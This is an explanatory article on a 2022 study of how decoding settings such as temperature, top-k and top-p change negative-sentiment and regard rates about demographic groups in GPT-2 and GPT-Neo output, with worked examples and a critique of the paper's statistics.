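# How Decoding Settings Affect Fairness in Generated Text: The 2022 Study by Dhamala, Kumar, Gupta, Chang and Galstyan

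## The study and the decoding settings it tested

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next, and a separate rule, the decoding algorithm, picks one. Most decoding algorithms have a parameter that the user can change, and its value is the decoding setting. In *An Analysis of the Effects of Decoding Algorithms on Fairness*, Dhamala, Kumar and colleagues (2022) asked whether the setting affects how fairly a model writes about different demographic groups, such as men and women, or Christians, Muslims and atheists. Changing only the setting changed how often the model wrote negatively about a group, and sometimes changed which group it portrayed more favorably. Settings that made the text more varied also made more of it negative.

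Dhamala and colleagues counted a text as negative when software classified either its sentiment (overall tone) or its regard (how well or badly it makes a reader think of the group it mentions) as negative. They generated the texts with GPT-2, from OpenAI, and GPT-Neo 1.3B, from the research group EleutherAI.

The paper went up on the preprint server arXiv in October 2022 and appeared at the 2022 IEEE Spoken Language Technology workshop, whose proceedings have a 2023 copyright line. The two versions differ slightly. Only the preprint has a related-work section and appendices. In its conclusion, Dhamala and colleagues wrote that commonly used settings "are not optimal for fairness"; in the proceedings, they made the safer claim that these settings "may not be best for fairness".

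Jwala Dhamala and Varun Kumar contributed equally, according to a note on the first page. The other authors are Rahul Gupta, Kai-Wei Chang and Aram Galstyan. All five list Amazon's Alexa AI group as an affiliation. Chang also lists the University of California, Los Angeles, and Galstyan also lists the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute.

Galstyan, the last-listed author, has a doctorate in theoretical condensed matter physics and formerly directed the Artificial Intelligence Division at the USC Information Sciences Institute, which describes his work as being at the intersection of machine learning, information theory and statistical physics. He also co-wrote *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (Mehrabi, Morstatter and colleagues, 2019), which catalogued sources of bias and definitions of fairness. The 2022 paper does not describe his specific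 contribution.

### From probabilities to a chosen token

For each token i in its vocabulary, a model computes a raw score, or logit, u_i. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$P_i = \frac{\exp(u_i)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j)}$$

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, including token i. After the decoding algorithm picks a token, the program adds it to the text and the model computes new probabilities for the next position, so small differences at each step accumulate. Suppose that at each of 20 steps, some token has a 5% chance of being picked. Free sampling will pick at least one such token in about 64% of passages (1 − 0.95²⁰), while a rule that always removes these tokens will never pick one.

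Greedy decoding, the obvious rule, takes the most probable token every time. Beam search keeps several partial texts going to look for the most probable passage. It works reasonably well in translation, where the input determines most of the output, but badly in open-ended generation, where a prompt allows many acceptable continuations. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) showed that GPT-2 Large repeated itself endlessly under beam search. Sampling from the unmodified probabilities produced text that drifted into nonsense, which they blamed on the "unreliable tail", tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together come up too often.

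Temperature, top-k and top-p are three ways to make a model less likely to sample improbable tokens. We can illustrate each one with a model that can choose among only four tokens, A to D, with probabilities 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05.

Temperature divides every logit by a number t before the softmax:

$$P_i(t) = \frac{\exp(u_i/t)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/t)}$$

At t = 1 nothing changes. A lower t sharpens the probabilities, so that likely tokens become likelier still, and a higher t flattens them. Dividing the logits by t has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/t and rescaling. At t = 0.5 that means squaring: 0.25, 0.09, 0.0225 and 0.0025, which sum to 0.365. Dividing each by that sum gives about 0.685, 0.247, 0.062 and 0.007. Token D is still possible, but its chance has dropped from one in 20 to about one in 146. (A temperature of exactly 0 would mean dividing by zero; *The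 Token Not Taken* (2026) notes that software offering it usually switches to greedy or near-greedy decoding.)

Both versions of the paper contain an error in the formula for temperature. The denominator sums over every token except the one whose probability is being calculated. For the four tokens at t = 1, this would give 1.00, 0.43, 0.18 and 0.05, which add up to 1.66. At t = 0.5, token A would get a "probability" of 2.17. The error probably did not affect the results, because Dhamala and colleagues generated their text with Hugging Face's transformers software package.

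Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, discards the others and rescales what is left. With the tokens numbered from most to least probable:

$$\hat{P}_i = \frac{P_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} P_j} \text{ for } i \le k, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

With k = 2, tokens A and B have a combined probability of 0.80, so their new probabilities are 0.50/0.80 = 0.625 and 0.30/0.80 = 0.375. Fan, Lewis and Dauphin (2018), in *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation*, used the method with k = 10 to generate stories. They found it much better than beam search, which produced short, generic sentences. They also thought it safer than unrestricted sampling, where one very unlikely word can make the rest of the text worse because the model wasn't trained on such mistakes.

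The weakness of top-k is that k stays the same however the model's probabilities are distributed. When dozens of next words are reasonable, a small k makes the text bland. When only one or two are reasonable, a large k lets in bad candidates, and the rescaling then raises their probabilities.

Holtzman and colleagues proposed top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, as the remedy. It keeps the smallest set of tokens V⁽ᵖ⁾ whose probabilities add up to at least p, and rescales in the same way:

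$$\sum_{i \in V^{(p)}} P_i \ge p$$

With p = 0.9, top-p keeps A, B and C and drops D, because A and B total only 0.80 and adding C brings the total to 0.95. If A had a probability of 0.92, top-p would keep only A, while top-k with k = 2 would still keep two tokens. The definition of top-p has to specify the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, because the whole vocabulary also meets that threshold. Dhamala and colleagues leave the word "smallest" out of their definition, but their description of the method makes clear that they intend it.

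| Setting | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Temperature, t = 0.5 | 0.685 | 0.247 | 0.062 | 0.007 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 0.526 | 0.316 | 0.158 | 0 |

The three settings can affect fairness even though none of them changes the order of the tokens. In an invented example, an unflattering word is token A when the prompt mentions one group and token C when it mentions another. Unmodified sampling picks that word 50% of the time for the first group and 15% for the second, a gap of 35 percentage points. At k = 2 the figures are 62.5% and zero, and at t = 0.5 they are about 68% and 6%. Either setting nearly doubles the gap, although the model and its ranking of the words stay the same. The effect would be different if the unflattering words were in other positions, so researchers have to measure it.

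### The values in the study

Dhamala and colleagues tested 25 settings: p from 0.1 to 0.9 and t from 0.4 to 0.9, both in steps of 0.1, and ten values of k from 10 to 2,000. Low values of p are very restrictive. In the four-token example, every value from 0.1 to 0.5 keeps only token A, which amounts to greedy decoding.

The study tested only temperatures below 1, so even its "high" temperatures sharpen the model's original probabilities, though less than the low ones do. The results don't show what happens at t = 1 or above.

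The authors also varied one algorithm at a time, while users often combine them. *MAGA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of machine-generated text, lists the settings for eight more recent models. Four of them ran at t = 1 and p = 1 with no limit on k, which is unmodified sampling. Google's gemma-3-12b-it ran with p = 0.95 and k = 64, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with t = 0.6 and p = 0.9. These are the same parameters as in 2022, and finding a good temperature still typically takes ad hoc experimentation for each application, according to *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods.

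### Why the question was open

Earlier research on decoding judged the algorithms on quality and diversity. Nadeem, He and colleagues (2020), in *A Systematic Characterization of Sampling Algorithms for Open-ended Language Generation*, compared the same three algorithms over many settings, using a small GPT-2 that they had trained further on news text. Crowdworkers rated how likely each sentence was to appear in a news article, and automatic scores measured diversity. When the researchers tuned the algorithms to produce equally diverse text, the quality was about equal too. They did not examine whom the sentences were about or how the sentences described those people.

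Fairness researchers did the reverse. They varied the prompts, the groups and the scoring, and usually left decoding at a single setting. In an appendix to the preprint, Dhamala and colleagues listed what ten earlier fairness papers had used:

| Decoding setting | Number of papers |
|---|---|
| Unknown | 3 |
| p = 0.9 | 3 |
| t = 1.0 | 1 |
| k = 40 with t = 0.7 | 1 |
| p = 0.95 and k = 40 | 1 |
| k = 40 with t = 0.7, and separately p = 0.95 | 1 |

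One of the three unknowns is *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* by Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019), which introduced regard. Chang also co-authored the 2022 study, and four of the ten papers on the list share at least one author with it, so the criticism covers the team's own earlier practice. Another unknown is *Defining and Evaluating Fair Natural Language Generation* by Yeo and Chen (2020). They generated 25 sentences per prompt with GPT-2 and XLNet and compared the professions that came up for women and for men, but did not state how they sampled. Someone who repeats that experiment and gets a different result cannot tell whether decoding is the reason.

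The appendix and the introduction each name three works that omit decoding details, but only Yeo and Chen's paper is in both lists. The appendix gives settings for the other two works named in the introduction (t = 1.0 and p = 0.9). The proceedings version kept the introduction and dropped the appendix, so its readers get the less reliable list. Of the seven papers with a known setting, only the three at p = 0.9 used a setting that the study tested.

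The value p = 0.9 is probably popular partly because it was a software default. The appendix describes it as the default of Hugging Face's transformers library, as of release 4.12.3, though the accompanying footnote points specifically to an example text-generation script that comes with the library. A researcher who ran that script without changing p would have used 0.9.

Dhamala and colleagues call their work the first comprehensive analysis of how decoding affects fairness, but they overstate its novelty when they write in the abstract that the effect "has not been studied". Roberts and colleagues (2020) had already found a large effect of decoding on gender in machine translation, though the source text determines most of the output in that task. In *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation*, they reported that beam search produced "she" in only 4% of the places where the reference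 translation had it, compared with 35% for sampling.

A closer precedent for open-ended text was *Societal Biases in Language Generation* (2021), in which Sheng, Chang and colleagues noted the lack of studies on decoding and compared greedy decoding, beam search, top-k and top-p on three models. They found that top-p gave more negative regard than top-k, but they tested only one setting of each: k = 40 with t = 0.7 for top-k, and p = 0.95 for top-p. Because they lowered the temperature only for top-k, the difference could come from the algorithms or from how much of the distribution's tail each setting allowed. Separating the two requires a range of settings for each algorithm, which Dhamala and colleagues tested. In their preprint, they also acknowledge a concurrent study by Akyürek and colleagues that varied temperature and top-k, so their claim to be first is strongest for the full set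 of three algorithms, with fairness, quality and diversity measured together.

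## How the study measured bias, diversity and quality

To measure bias, Dhamala and colleagues gave a model the opening words of a sentence about a member of some group and had it finish the sentence 100 times at each decoding setting. They then used software to calculate the percentage of results that were negative. They measured diversity with a formula and paid people to rate quality.

### Models and prompts

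The team picked the smallest version of GPT-2 and the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo because both were common. Neither model was trained to follow instructions. They only continue the text they are given, which suits a test built on sentence openings but makes the results a poor guide to chatbots. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) found that instruction-tuned models often judged marginalized groups more favorably when a prompt named the group outright, as one of the two prompt sets in the 2022 study does.

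Most of the results come from ROPrompt, a set of sentence openings that Sheng and colleagues wrote for their 2019 paper on regard. Five openings are about how others see a person ("XYZ was known for", "XYZ was regarded as") and five are about work ("XYZ worked as", "XYZ earned money by"). The tester replaces XYZ with a phrase such as "The woman" or "The gay person". Nothing else in the prompt changes, so any systematic difference in the output must come from the words for the group.

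The 2019 version covered six groups, and Dhamala and colleagues extended it to eleven: men and women; Black, White and Asian people; Christians, Muslims and atheists; and gay, lesbian and straight people. They don't state whether every group kept all ten openings. Their printed examples include "the christian man" and "the muslim man", so some comparisons between religions may cover only men.

Ten openings are also very few. In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) reworded the templates from earlier bias tests without changing their meaning. Across four tasks, the change in measured bias ranged from an 81% reduction to a 162% increase.

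The other prompts come from BOLD, a collection of 23,679 openings that Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues (2021) took from English Wikipedia. The 2022 study used only the gender section, which has 3,204 openings, such as "Anthony Tyler Quinn is an American actor who". They all come from articles about actors and actresses, so that differences between professions wouldn't be mistaken for differences between men and women. The researchers removed people's names so that the names wouldn't influence the scores. They presumably did this after generating the text, as in the BOLD paper, because an opening like "It wasn't until 1962 that Alice Faye" doesn't indicate gender without the name.

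*Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that templates give a tester precise control but little variety, while natural text is varied but may contain biases of its own. In BOLD, the openings about men and women are different sentences, and Wikipedia's own sentences had negative regard in 7.4% of cases for men and 5.8% for women. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) corrects for this by subtracting the negative-regard score of the Wikipedia text from that of the model's text. Dhamala and colleagues describe no such correction. Because the openings stay the same across settings, the lack of a correction doesn't affect how one group's negative rate changes between them, but it can affect the size of the gap between two groups and the setting at which one group's rate overtakes the other's.

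### Sampling

The team took its 25 settings from the earlier comparison by Nadeem and colleagues. If each group had ten openings, generating 100 texts per opening would give 1,000 texts per group at each setting. Across eleven groups, 25 settings and two models, the total would be 550,000 ROPrompt texts.

The researchers kept only the first sentence of each text, because it is likely to be about the person in the prompt, while later sentences may be about someone else. The study therefore can't detect negative descriptions that appear later in a text.

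### Scoring sentiment and regard

The study scored sentiment with VADER, a program that looks up the emotional value of each word in a dictionary, adjusts for context with a set of rules, and gives the whole text a score from −1 to 1. Dhamala and colleagues counted scores of −0.25 or lower as negative, a cut-off they chose by trying VADER on texts whose sentiment they knew. VADER's creators recommend −0.05, and the BOLD paper used −0.5. A sentence that scores −0.3 is therefore negative in the 2022 study but neutral in the BOLD paper.

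VADER doesn't learn associations from data, so it may be less prone to bias than a trained classifier, as Sheng and colleagues argued in their 2021 survey. But it isn't very accurate. For the BOLD paper, crowdworkers labeled 1,960 texts from the gender section. They agreed with only 46% of VADER's negative labels, and VADER found only 53% of the texts they labeled negative. The looser cut-off of 2022 would catch more of these texts, but probably with more false alarms. When Akyürek, Kocyigit and colleagues (2022) replaced VADER with another sentiment classifier in *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation*, the small difference between GPT-2's texts about women and men changed direction.

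Errors like these distort a gap even when they affect both groups equally. Suppose a classifier catches a share h of the negative texts and wrongly flags a share f of the others. Then:

$$\text{measured gap} = (h - f) \times \text{true gap}$$

With h = 0.53, the measured gap is at most 53% of the true one. If h or f differs between the groups, the classifier can also produce a gap where none exists.

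A more basic limitation of sentiment is that it ignores whom the text is about. Sheng and colleagues illustrated this in 2019 with the sentence "XYZ was a pimp and her friend was happy", which has positive sentiment but negative regard for XYZ. "XYZ, known for his kindness, had died alone" has negative sentiment but positive regard. VADER's scores correlated with people's regard labels at 0.69 for the openings about respect but only 0.54 for those about work, where a neutrally worded sentence can name a job that people look down on.

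Sheng and colleagues trained a classifier to score regard automatically, basing it on BERT, an existing language model. Three people labeled each of 360 machine-written sentences, with the group's name replaced by "XYZ" so that their attitudes to the group wouldn't affect the label. The researchers dropped unclear cases and split the remaining 302 sentences into 212 for training, 60 for development and 30 for testing. The classifier's accuracy was 78% for respect and 79% for occupation. These are rough estimates, because each of the 30 test sentences counts for more than three percentage points.

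That was the original classifier, and Dhamala and colleagues may have used a later one. They link to a code repository, *nlg-bias*, without naming a release. Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019) offer three versions there: regard1, with a test accuracy of 77%; regard2, with 80%; and a model from December 2020, trained on about 1,700 sentences, with 84% on a new test set. Dhamala and colleagues cite *Towards Controllable Biases in Language Generation* by Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2020) for their description of regard. That paper used regard2, which is weak evidence that the 2022 study did too.

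The regard classifier's original training sentences covered men, women, and Black, White, gay and straight people, so the BOLD team calculated regard only for gender and for Black and White Americans. The 2022 study also applied the classifier to Asians, lesbians, Christians, Muslims and atheists, without separately checking its accuracy for these groups. Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification* that training on templates alone makes the classifier hard to apply to realistic sentences. This is a bigger problem for BOLD than for ROPrompt, which uses the same kind of template.

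Researchers still use both tools. *AccessEval* (2025), a benchmark of disability bias, combines them with a language model that judges the relevance, completeness, accuracy and clarity of each answer.

### Measuring diversity and quality

Dhamala and colleagues measured diversity by the entropy of trigrams, which are sequences of three words. If r(g) is the share of all trigrams in a set of texts that are the trigram g, then:

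$$H = -\sum_g r(g)\,\log r(g)$$

The sentence "the man worked as a cook" has four trigrams. If a model writes it twice, each trigram makes up 1/4 of the total and the entropy is log 4, or about 1.39 with natural logarithms. If the second sentence ends in "guard" instead, three trigrams make up 1/4 each and two make up 1/8 each, and the entropy rises to 1.56. Two sentences of this length with no trigram in common would have an entropy of log 8, or 2.08.

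The study's charts show entropy values of roughly 8 to 10. If the logarithms are natural (the paper doesn't specify the base), 8 corresponds to about 3,000 equally common trigrams and 10 to about 22,000. Entropy measures only variety in wording, so nonsense scores high, and so does the same insult worded in many different ways.

To measure quality, the researchers drew 150 texts at random from each setting and had at least three American crowdworkers rate each one from 1 (very poor) to 6 (excellent). The instructions covered grammar, sense, fit with the prompt, information and naturalness but didn't mention offensiveness, so a fluent but offensive text could get a top rating. Mean ratings for the settings fell roughly between 3.25 and 4.5, where 3 is fair, 4 average and 5 good.

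The raters agreed fairly well. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.72 for top-k, 0.70 for top-p and 0.655 for temperature, counting close ratings as partial agreement. But 150 texts spread over eleven groups is only about 14 per group. That may be enough to estimate a setting's average quality, but not to tell whether a model writes worse sentences about some groups than others.

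### Checking the scores on bad text

Some settings produce more garbled text than others. If the classifiers tended to misclassify garbled text as negative, a change in the negative rate could simply reflect a change in quality. Dhamala and colleagues ran two checks for this problem.

The researchers first had people label 164 texts that raters had scored as low in quality. The human labels correlated with the automatic ones at 0.72 for regard and 0.51 for sentiment. The sentiment figure is almost the same as the 0.516 that the BOLD team found on a broader sample, so VADER, the sentiment classifier, seems to do no worse on low-quality text. But correlation can miss a consistent error, because a classifier that rated every garbled text somewhat too negative could still rank the texts correctly.

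In the second check, which addresses that problem more directly, the researchers randomly swapped words in 1,489 highly rated sentences, producing strings like "the his earned money person selling in own car". With 10% swaps, the share of sentences classed as negative in regard fell from 23.89% to 23.70%. With 50% swaps, it fell to 21.72%, a figure that appears only in the preprint's appendix. The share with negative sentiment fell from 15.84% to 15.43% with 50% swaps. Scrambling the words therefore slightly lowered the measured negative rates rather than inflating them.

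The swapping test is limited because it keeps all the original words. VADER relies mostly on individual words, so its scores were bound to change little. Loose sampling also produces bad text by picking strange words, which the test doesn't cover.

### When 100 texts count as one

At p = 0.1, top-p usually amounts to greedy decoding. The 100 texts for an opening are then nearly identical, so 1,000 texts about a group are effectively about ten sentences repeated 100 times each. If the classifier changes its label for one of those sentences, the group's negative rate moves by ten percentage points.

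In 2021, Sheng and colleagues left out regard scores for greedy decoding and beam search because these methods give one text per prompt, which left only ten texts per group, compared with 1,000 for each sampling method. The same reasoning may apply to low values of p in the 2022 study, but this is an inference from how top-p works, and Dhamala and colleagues don't discuss it.

A standard formula for clustered data shows how much it could matter. With N texts in batches of m, and a correlation of ρ between the labels within a batch, the texts carry as much information as this many independent ones:

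$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

For 1,000 texts in batches of 100 and a negative rate of 25%:

| Correlation within an opening (ρ) | Effective number of texts | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1.4 |
| 0.1 | 92 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 9.7 |
| 1 | 10 | 13.7 |

These errors apply to conclusions about how a model writes about a group in general. Someone interested only in these ten openings could use the rates as they are. Weeber and colleagues had a similar problem in 2026, when they drew 200 answers to each prompt. They clustered their standard errors by prompt so that repeated answers wouldn't count as independent evidence. Dhamala and colleagues don't report clustered standard errors for their negative rates.

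The texts generated at low p were probably not all exact copies. GPT-Neo's reported rate of negative regard for Christians at low p is 14.2%, but if each of ten openings always produced the same text, the rate would be a multiple of 10%. Either the texts still varied somewhat or the extended ROPrompt has a different number of openings. Repetition is much less of a problem for BOLD, because its 3,204 gender openings would produce thousands of different sentences even if the model always chose the most probable token.

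## What happened when the settings changed

Changing the decoding setting was enough to double the share of negative texts about some groups. Dhamala and colleagues varied k in top-k sampling while keeping the model, GPT-2, and the prompts the same. The share of texts with negative regard ranged from 16.5% to 36.8% for Asian people, from 17.4% to 36.3% for Christians and from 17.6% to 31.8% for straight people.

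Some rates changed much less. The standard deviations across settings range from 0.03 to 7.71 for top-p, 0.03 to 7.32 for top-k and 0.05 to 8.84 for temperature, presumably in percentage points. Dhamala and colleagues call the large variation consistent across algorithms, models and datasets, but a standard deviation of 0.03 means some rate hardly changed, and they don't identify which one. Rates varied more for Asian people, Christians and straight people than for the groups the models wrote about more negatively.

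The researchers printed a few of the texts. Given "the woman worked as a", the model continued with "prostitute for a year before she was arrested" at p = 0.2 and "social worker for several years" at p = 0.8. It wrote that the Christian man was regarded as "a god" at p = 0.1 and as "trying to undermine christianity" at p = 0.9. The text about the woman was kinder at the higher p, while the text about the Christian man was harsher. Each text is one of 100 generated for its prompt and setting, so these examples are not evidence of a trend.

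### Reversals

In two cases, changing the setting reversed which group fared better. With GPT-2 and top-p, text about Christians had a lower rate of negative sentiment than text about Muslims at low values of p, but the order reversed near p = 0.65. With GPT-Neo and top-k, the order of Black and white people reversed near k = 250. Two researchers testing GPT-2 on the same prompts could therefore disagree about which religion it favors if one used p = 0.5 and the other used p = 0.9.

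Both reversals are in sentiment, not regard. Dhamala and colleagues don't report a significance test for either. With 1,000 independent texts per group and negative rates around 15%, two rates would have to differ by about 3 percentage points to be significant at the 5% level, and by more if texts from the same opening resemble each other. For a reversal to be convincing, one group's rate would have to be higher by at least that much below the crossing and lower by at least that much above it.

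Research on diffusion language models, which fill in masked positions over several steps instead of writing from left to right, supports the general idea that settings can change a ranking. In *Beyond Model Weights*, Saito, Oba and colleagues (2026) found that the ranking of three such models by bias often changed with the sampling settings.

### Why the gap narrowed

As p, k and t increased, the average gap between related groups shrank because the better-treated group got worse faster than the other. Dhamala and colleagues give two examples, both for negative regard. They don't state the exact settings, but the figures presumably come from the two ends of the tested ranges.

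| Group | Low setting | High setting | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women (GPT-2, temperature) | 15.6% | 28.1% | +12.5 |
| Men (GPT-2, temperature) | 26.6% | 32.9% | +6.3 |
| **Gap** | 11.0 | 4.8 | −6.2 |
| Christians (GPT-Neo, top-p) | 14.2% | 34.9% | +20.7 |
| Atheists (GPT-Neo, top-p) | 37.6% | 45.5% | +7.9 |
| **Gap** | 23.4 | 10.6 | −12.8 |

The low-p figures for Christians and atheists are the least certain, because at low p the 100 texts for each opening are largely repeats.

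To summarize the gap across all groups, the researchers averaged the absolute differences between pairs of related groups. For three groups with negative rates a, b and c, this average depends only on the highest and lowest rates:

$$\frac{|a-b| + |b-c| + |a-c|}{3} = \frac{2}{3}\left(\max(a,b,c) - \min(a,b,c)\right)$$

The middle group can move anywhere between the other two without changing the result. The average also has no sign, so it is the same whether Christians are five points ahead of Muslims or five points behind. Individual pairs can depart from the overall trend. For example, GPT-Neo's rates of negative regard for men and women were nearly equal at p = 0.5, in the middle of the range.

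### Is a smaller gap fairer?

Dhamala and colleagues name two possible aims: low negative rates for every group, or similar rates for related groups. They write that the more important aim may depend on the application. The aims conflict in the two examples above, because the higher settings bring the rates closer together while the lower settings give every group a lower rate.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, use the term "levelling down" for equality achieved by making better-off groups, or everyone, worse off. Their example is an imaginary cancer-screening system that misses more cancers in Black patients than in white patients. Once the developers have improved detection for Black patients as far as they can, they could still close the remaining gap by missing more cancers in white patients, which would help nobody. Researchers often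 overlook such losses because they report only the difference between groups, not each group's result. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) makes the similar point that an audit can report a real improvement in a classifier's fairness while the classifier gets worse for everyone.

Mittelstadt and colleagues instead propose a minimum standard that a system must meet for every group. For generated text, this could be a maximum negative rate. If the limit were 30% (an arbitrary figure), GPT-2 would pass at the low temperature, with 15.6% for women and 26.6% for men, and fail at the high temperature, where the rate for men is 32.9%. A tester who looked only at the gap between women and men would choose the high temperature because the gap is smaller there.

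Equal rates still have some value. GPT-Neo wrote negatively about atheists 2.6 times as often as about Christians at low p, and 1.3 times as often at high p. Someone who read many of the high-p texts would get a weaker impression that atheists in particular are bad people. But the same reader would also see more negative texts about atheists, 45.5% instead of 37.6%. No group's negative rate falls, so the higher setting is fairer only if equality is valuable for its own sake.

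### How freer sampling can narrow a gap

An invented example, with numbers that don't come from the study, shows how a gap can depend on the setting. Suppose that the next word after a prompt can be neutral, negative or positive, with these probabilities:

| | Neutral | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Group B | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.20 |

If the decoding algorithm always takes the most probable word, group A always gets a neutral word and group B always gets a negative one. Temperature has a milder effect. At t = 0.5, it squares the odds between any two words. The odds of a negative word against a neutral one fall from 0.60 to 0.36 for group A and rise from 1.29 to 1.65 for group B. The negative rates are then:

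| Setting | Group A | Group B | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable word | 0% | 100% | 100 |
| t = 0.5 | 23.7% | 55.5% | 31.8 |
| t = 1 (full sampling) | 30% | 45% | 15 |

A restrictive setting makes the model's most likely outputs appear even more often. Freer sampling brings the gap back down to 15 points, which is the gap in the model's own probabilities.

The effect can be much smaller over many prompts than in this example, because the most probable word differs from prompt to prompt. In *Who Gets Unmasked?*, Che, Haque and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a conventional language model, write stories about people in 60 occupations. Switching from full sampling to greedy decoding raised the share of female main characters only from 78.6% to 81.7%.

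The effect was much larger in machine translation, where beam search produced "she" far less often than sampling did. However, *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation* compared two different models. The researchers trained the beam-search model for only a third of a full pass through the training data to make the overall translation scores equal.

The invented example accounts for the narrower gap but not for the rise in both groups' rates in the study, because group B's rate falls as sampling becomes freer. Both rates rise if group B's probabilities are changed to 0.45 for neutral and 0.35 for negative, which makes a negative word the second most probable choice for both groups. Between t = 0.5 and t = 1, group A's negative rate then rises from 23.7% to 30%, group B's rises from 33.6% to 35%, and the gap falls from 9.9 points to 5. The study found the same pattern, which could have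 arisen if negative words were often plausible continuations but not the most probable ones.

### Diversity and negative words

Settings that produced more diverse text also produced higher negative rates. The correlation was above 0.83 for ROPrompt and above 0.90 for BOLD, for every algorithm and for both regard and sentiment. Dhamala and colleagues report that it was significant at the 1% level.

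These correlations are high partly because the setting affects both quantities. Raising p allows less probable words, which makes the text more varied, so anything else that rises steadily with p will also correlate with diversity. A user can predict from the result what will happen when they raise p, k or t, but it doesn't show that variety itself makes text negative, or that no other method could produce varied text that isn't more negative.

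To find out why the two rise together, the researchers measured the percentage of generated words that were on a list of 4,783 negative words. This percentage increased with p for both models and both sets of prompts. In GPT-Neo's texts, it rose from 0.34% at p = 0.1 to 1.67% at p = 0.9 for Christians, and from 2.26% to 2.63% for atheists. Because the rise was much larger for Christians, the gap between the two groups halved, from 1.92 to 0.96 percentage points.

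The word count is a useful check on the regard results because it doesn't depend on the regard classifier, whose original training sentences didn't cover religion. It is a weaker check on the sentiment results, since VADER, like the word count, looks words up in a dictionary.

The count of negative words is an incomplete explanation, though. It shows that freer sampling produces more of them, but not why they were less likely to appear under restrictive settings. Dhamala and colleagues give no matching figures for positive words. If those also became more common, the texts may have become less bland in general, with more praise as well as more insults. Counting both kinds of words, and recording the probability the model assigned to each one, would help to separate these possibilities.

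### The claim about quality

Dhamala and colleagues concluded that negative rates and human ratings of quality are not correlated. Their own numbers suggest otherwise. They list twelve correlation coefficients, four for each algorithm, without labeling them. The four are probably for regard and sentiment on each of the two sets of prompts. Five of the coefficients come with a p-value (the probability of a correlation at least that strong arising by chance if there were no real relation), and seven don't:

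| Algorithm | Number of settings | Coefficients without a p-value | Coefficients with a p-value | Size needed for significance at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 6 | −0.88, −0.86, −0.84 | −0.28 (0.58) | 0.811 |
| Top-p | 9 | −0.73, −0.60 | −0.33 (0.37), −0.50 (0.19) | 0.666 |
| Top-k | 10 | −0.65, −0.63 | 0.27 (0.50), 0.23 (0.57) | 0.632 |

The last column uses the University of Sussex's *Table of critical values for Pearson's r* and assumes that each coefficient was calculated from one data point per setting. The reported p-values are broadly consistent with that assumption. For example, a coefficient of −0.28 from six points has a p-value of about 0.59, close to the reported 0.58.

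A negative coefficient means that settings with better-rated text had lower negative rates. Ten of the twelve coefficients are negative, including all seven without a p-value, which run from −0.60 to −0.88. The researchers gave p-values to mark the correlations that were not significant, which implies that the other seven were. But by the thresholds in the table, only five of the seven are significant, while −0.63 is borderline and −0.60 is not significant.

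The five weaker coefficients are not enough to support the claim, because with six to ten data points even a fairly strong correlation can fail to reach significance. Overall, better-rated text was often less negative when the researchers varied temperature, and probably also when they varied p. The evidence for top-k is mixed.

The sample sentences that crowdworkers saw when learning the rating scale may explain some of this relation. Dhamala and colleagues reproduce them in an appendix to the preprint. One sample of "poor" text repeats the words "dance, murder", and another is about someone who "started working as a racist". A sample of "excellent" text describes a woman who won the Nobel Prize twice. The samples also differ in fluency, but they may have encouraged raters to give unpleasant content a lower score.

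The charts for quality and diversity also show different rates of negative regard, although both are supposed to cover GPT-2's texts for ROPrompt. The scale runs from about 17.5% to 30% in the quality chart and from about 28% to 40% in the diversity chart. The researchers took the quality ratings from a random sample, but they don't explain why the sample's negative rates would be so much lower.

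If better text really is less negative, a user who wants fewer negative texts mainly has to give up diversity, not quality. But very restrictive settings do reduce quality, because they make a model repeat itself. In the text generated at p = 0.1, the Muslim man was regarded as "a good muslim and a good muslim by the muslim community", which is positive but badly written.

### No best algorithm, and no simple verdict on defaults

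Dhamala and colleagues found that, with enough tuning, all three algorithms can reach about the same combination of quality, diversity and negative rates, so none of them is best. Nadeem and colleagues had already found this for quality and diversity. They also found that combining algorithms gave no advantage. For example, top-k with k = 500 and t = 0.8 performed much like top-k alone with k = 30.

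The 2022 finding is based on reading scatter plots. According to their caption, top-k gave lower negative rates than top-p at the same diversity, while top-p had more settings that combined high quality with low negative rates. Without a statistical test, it isn't clear whether these differences are real.

Whether common settings are bad for fairness depends on whether fairness means low negative rates or equal ones. Dhamala and colleagues write in the preprint's appendix that some fairness papers use higher values of k, p and t, "which leads to more biased generation". Negative rates were indeed higher at those values, but the average gap was smaller. The popular setting p = 0.9 is the highest they tested for top-p, so it tends to be among the worst choices for keeping negative rates low and among the best for making them equal. The published version's softer wording about common settings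 therefore fits these results better than the preprint's.

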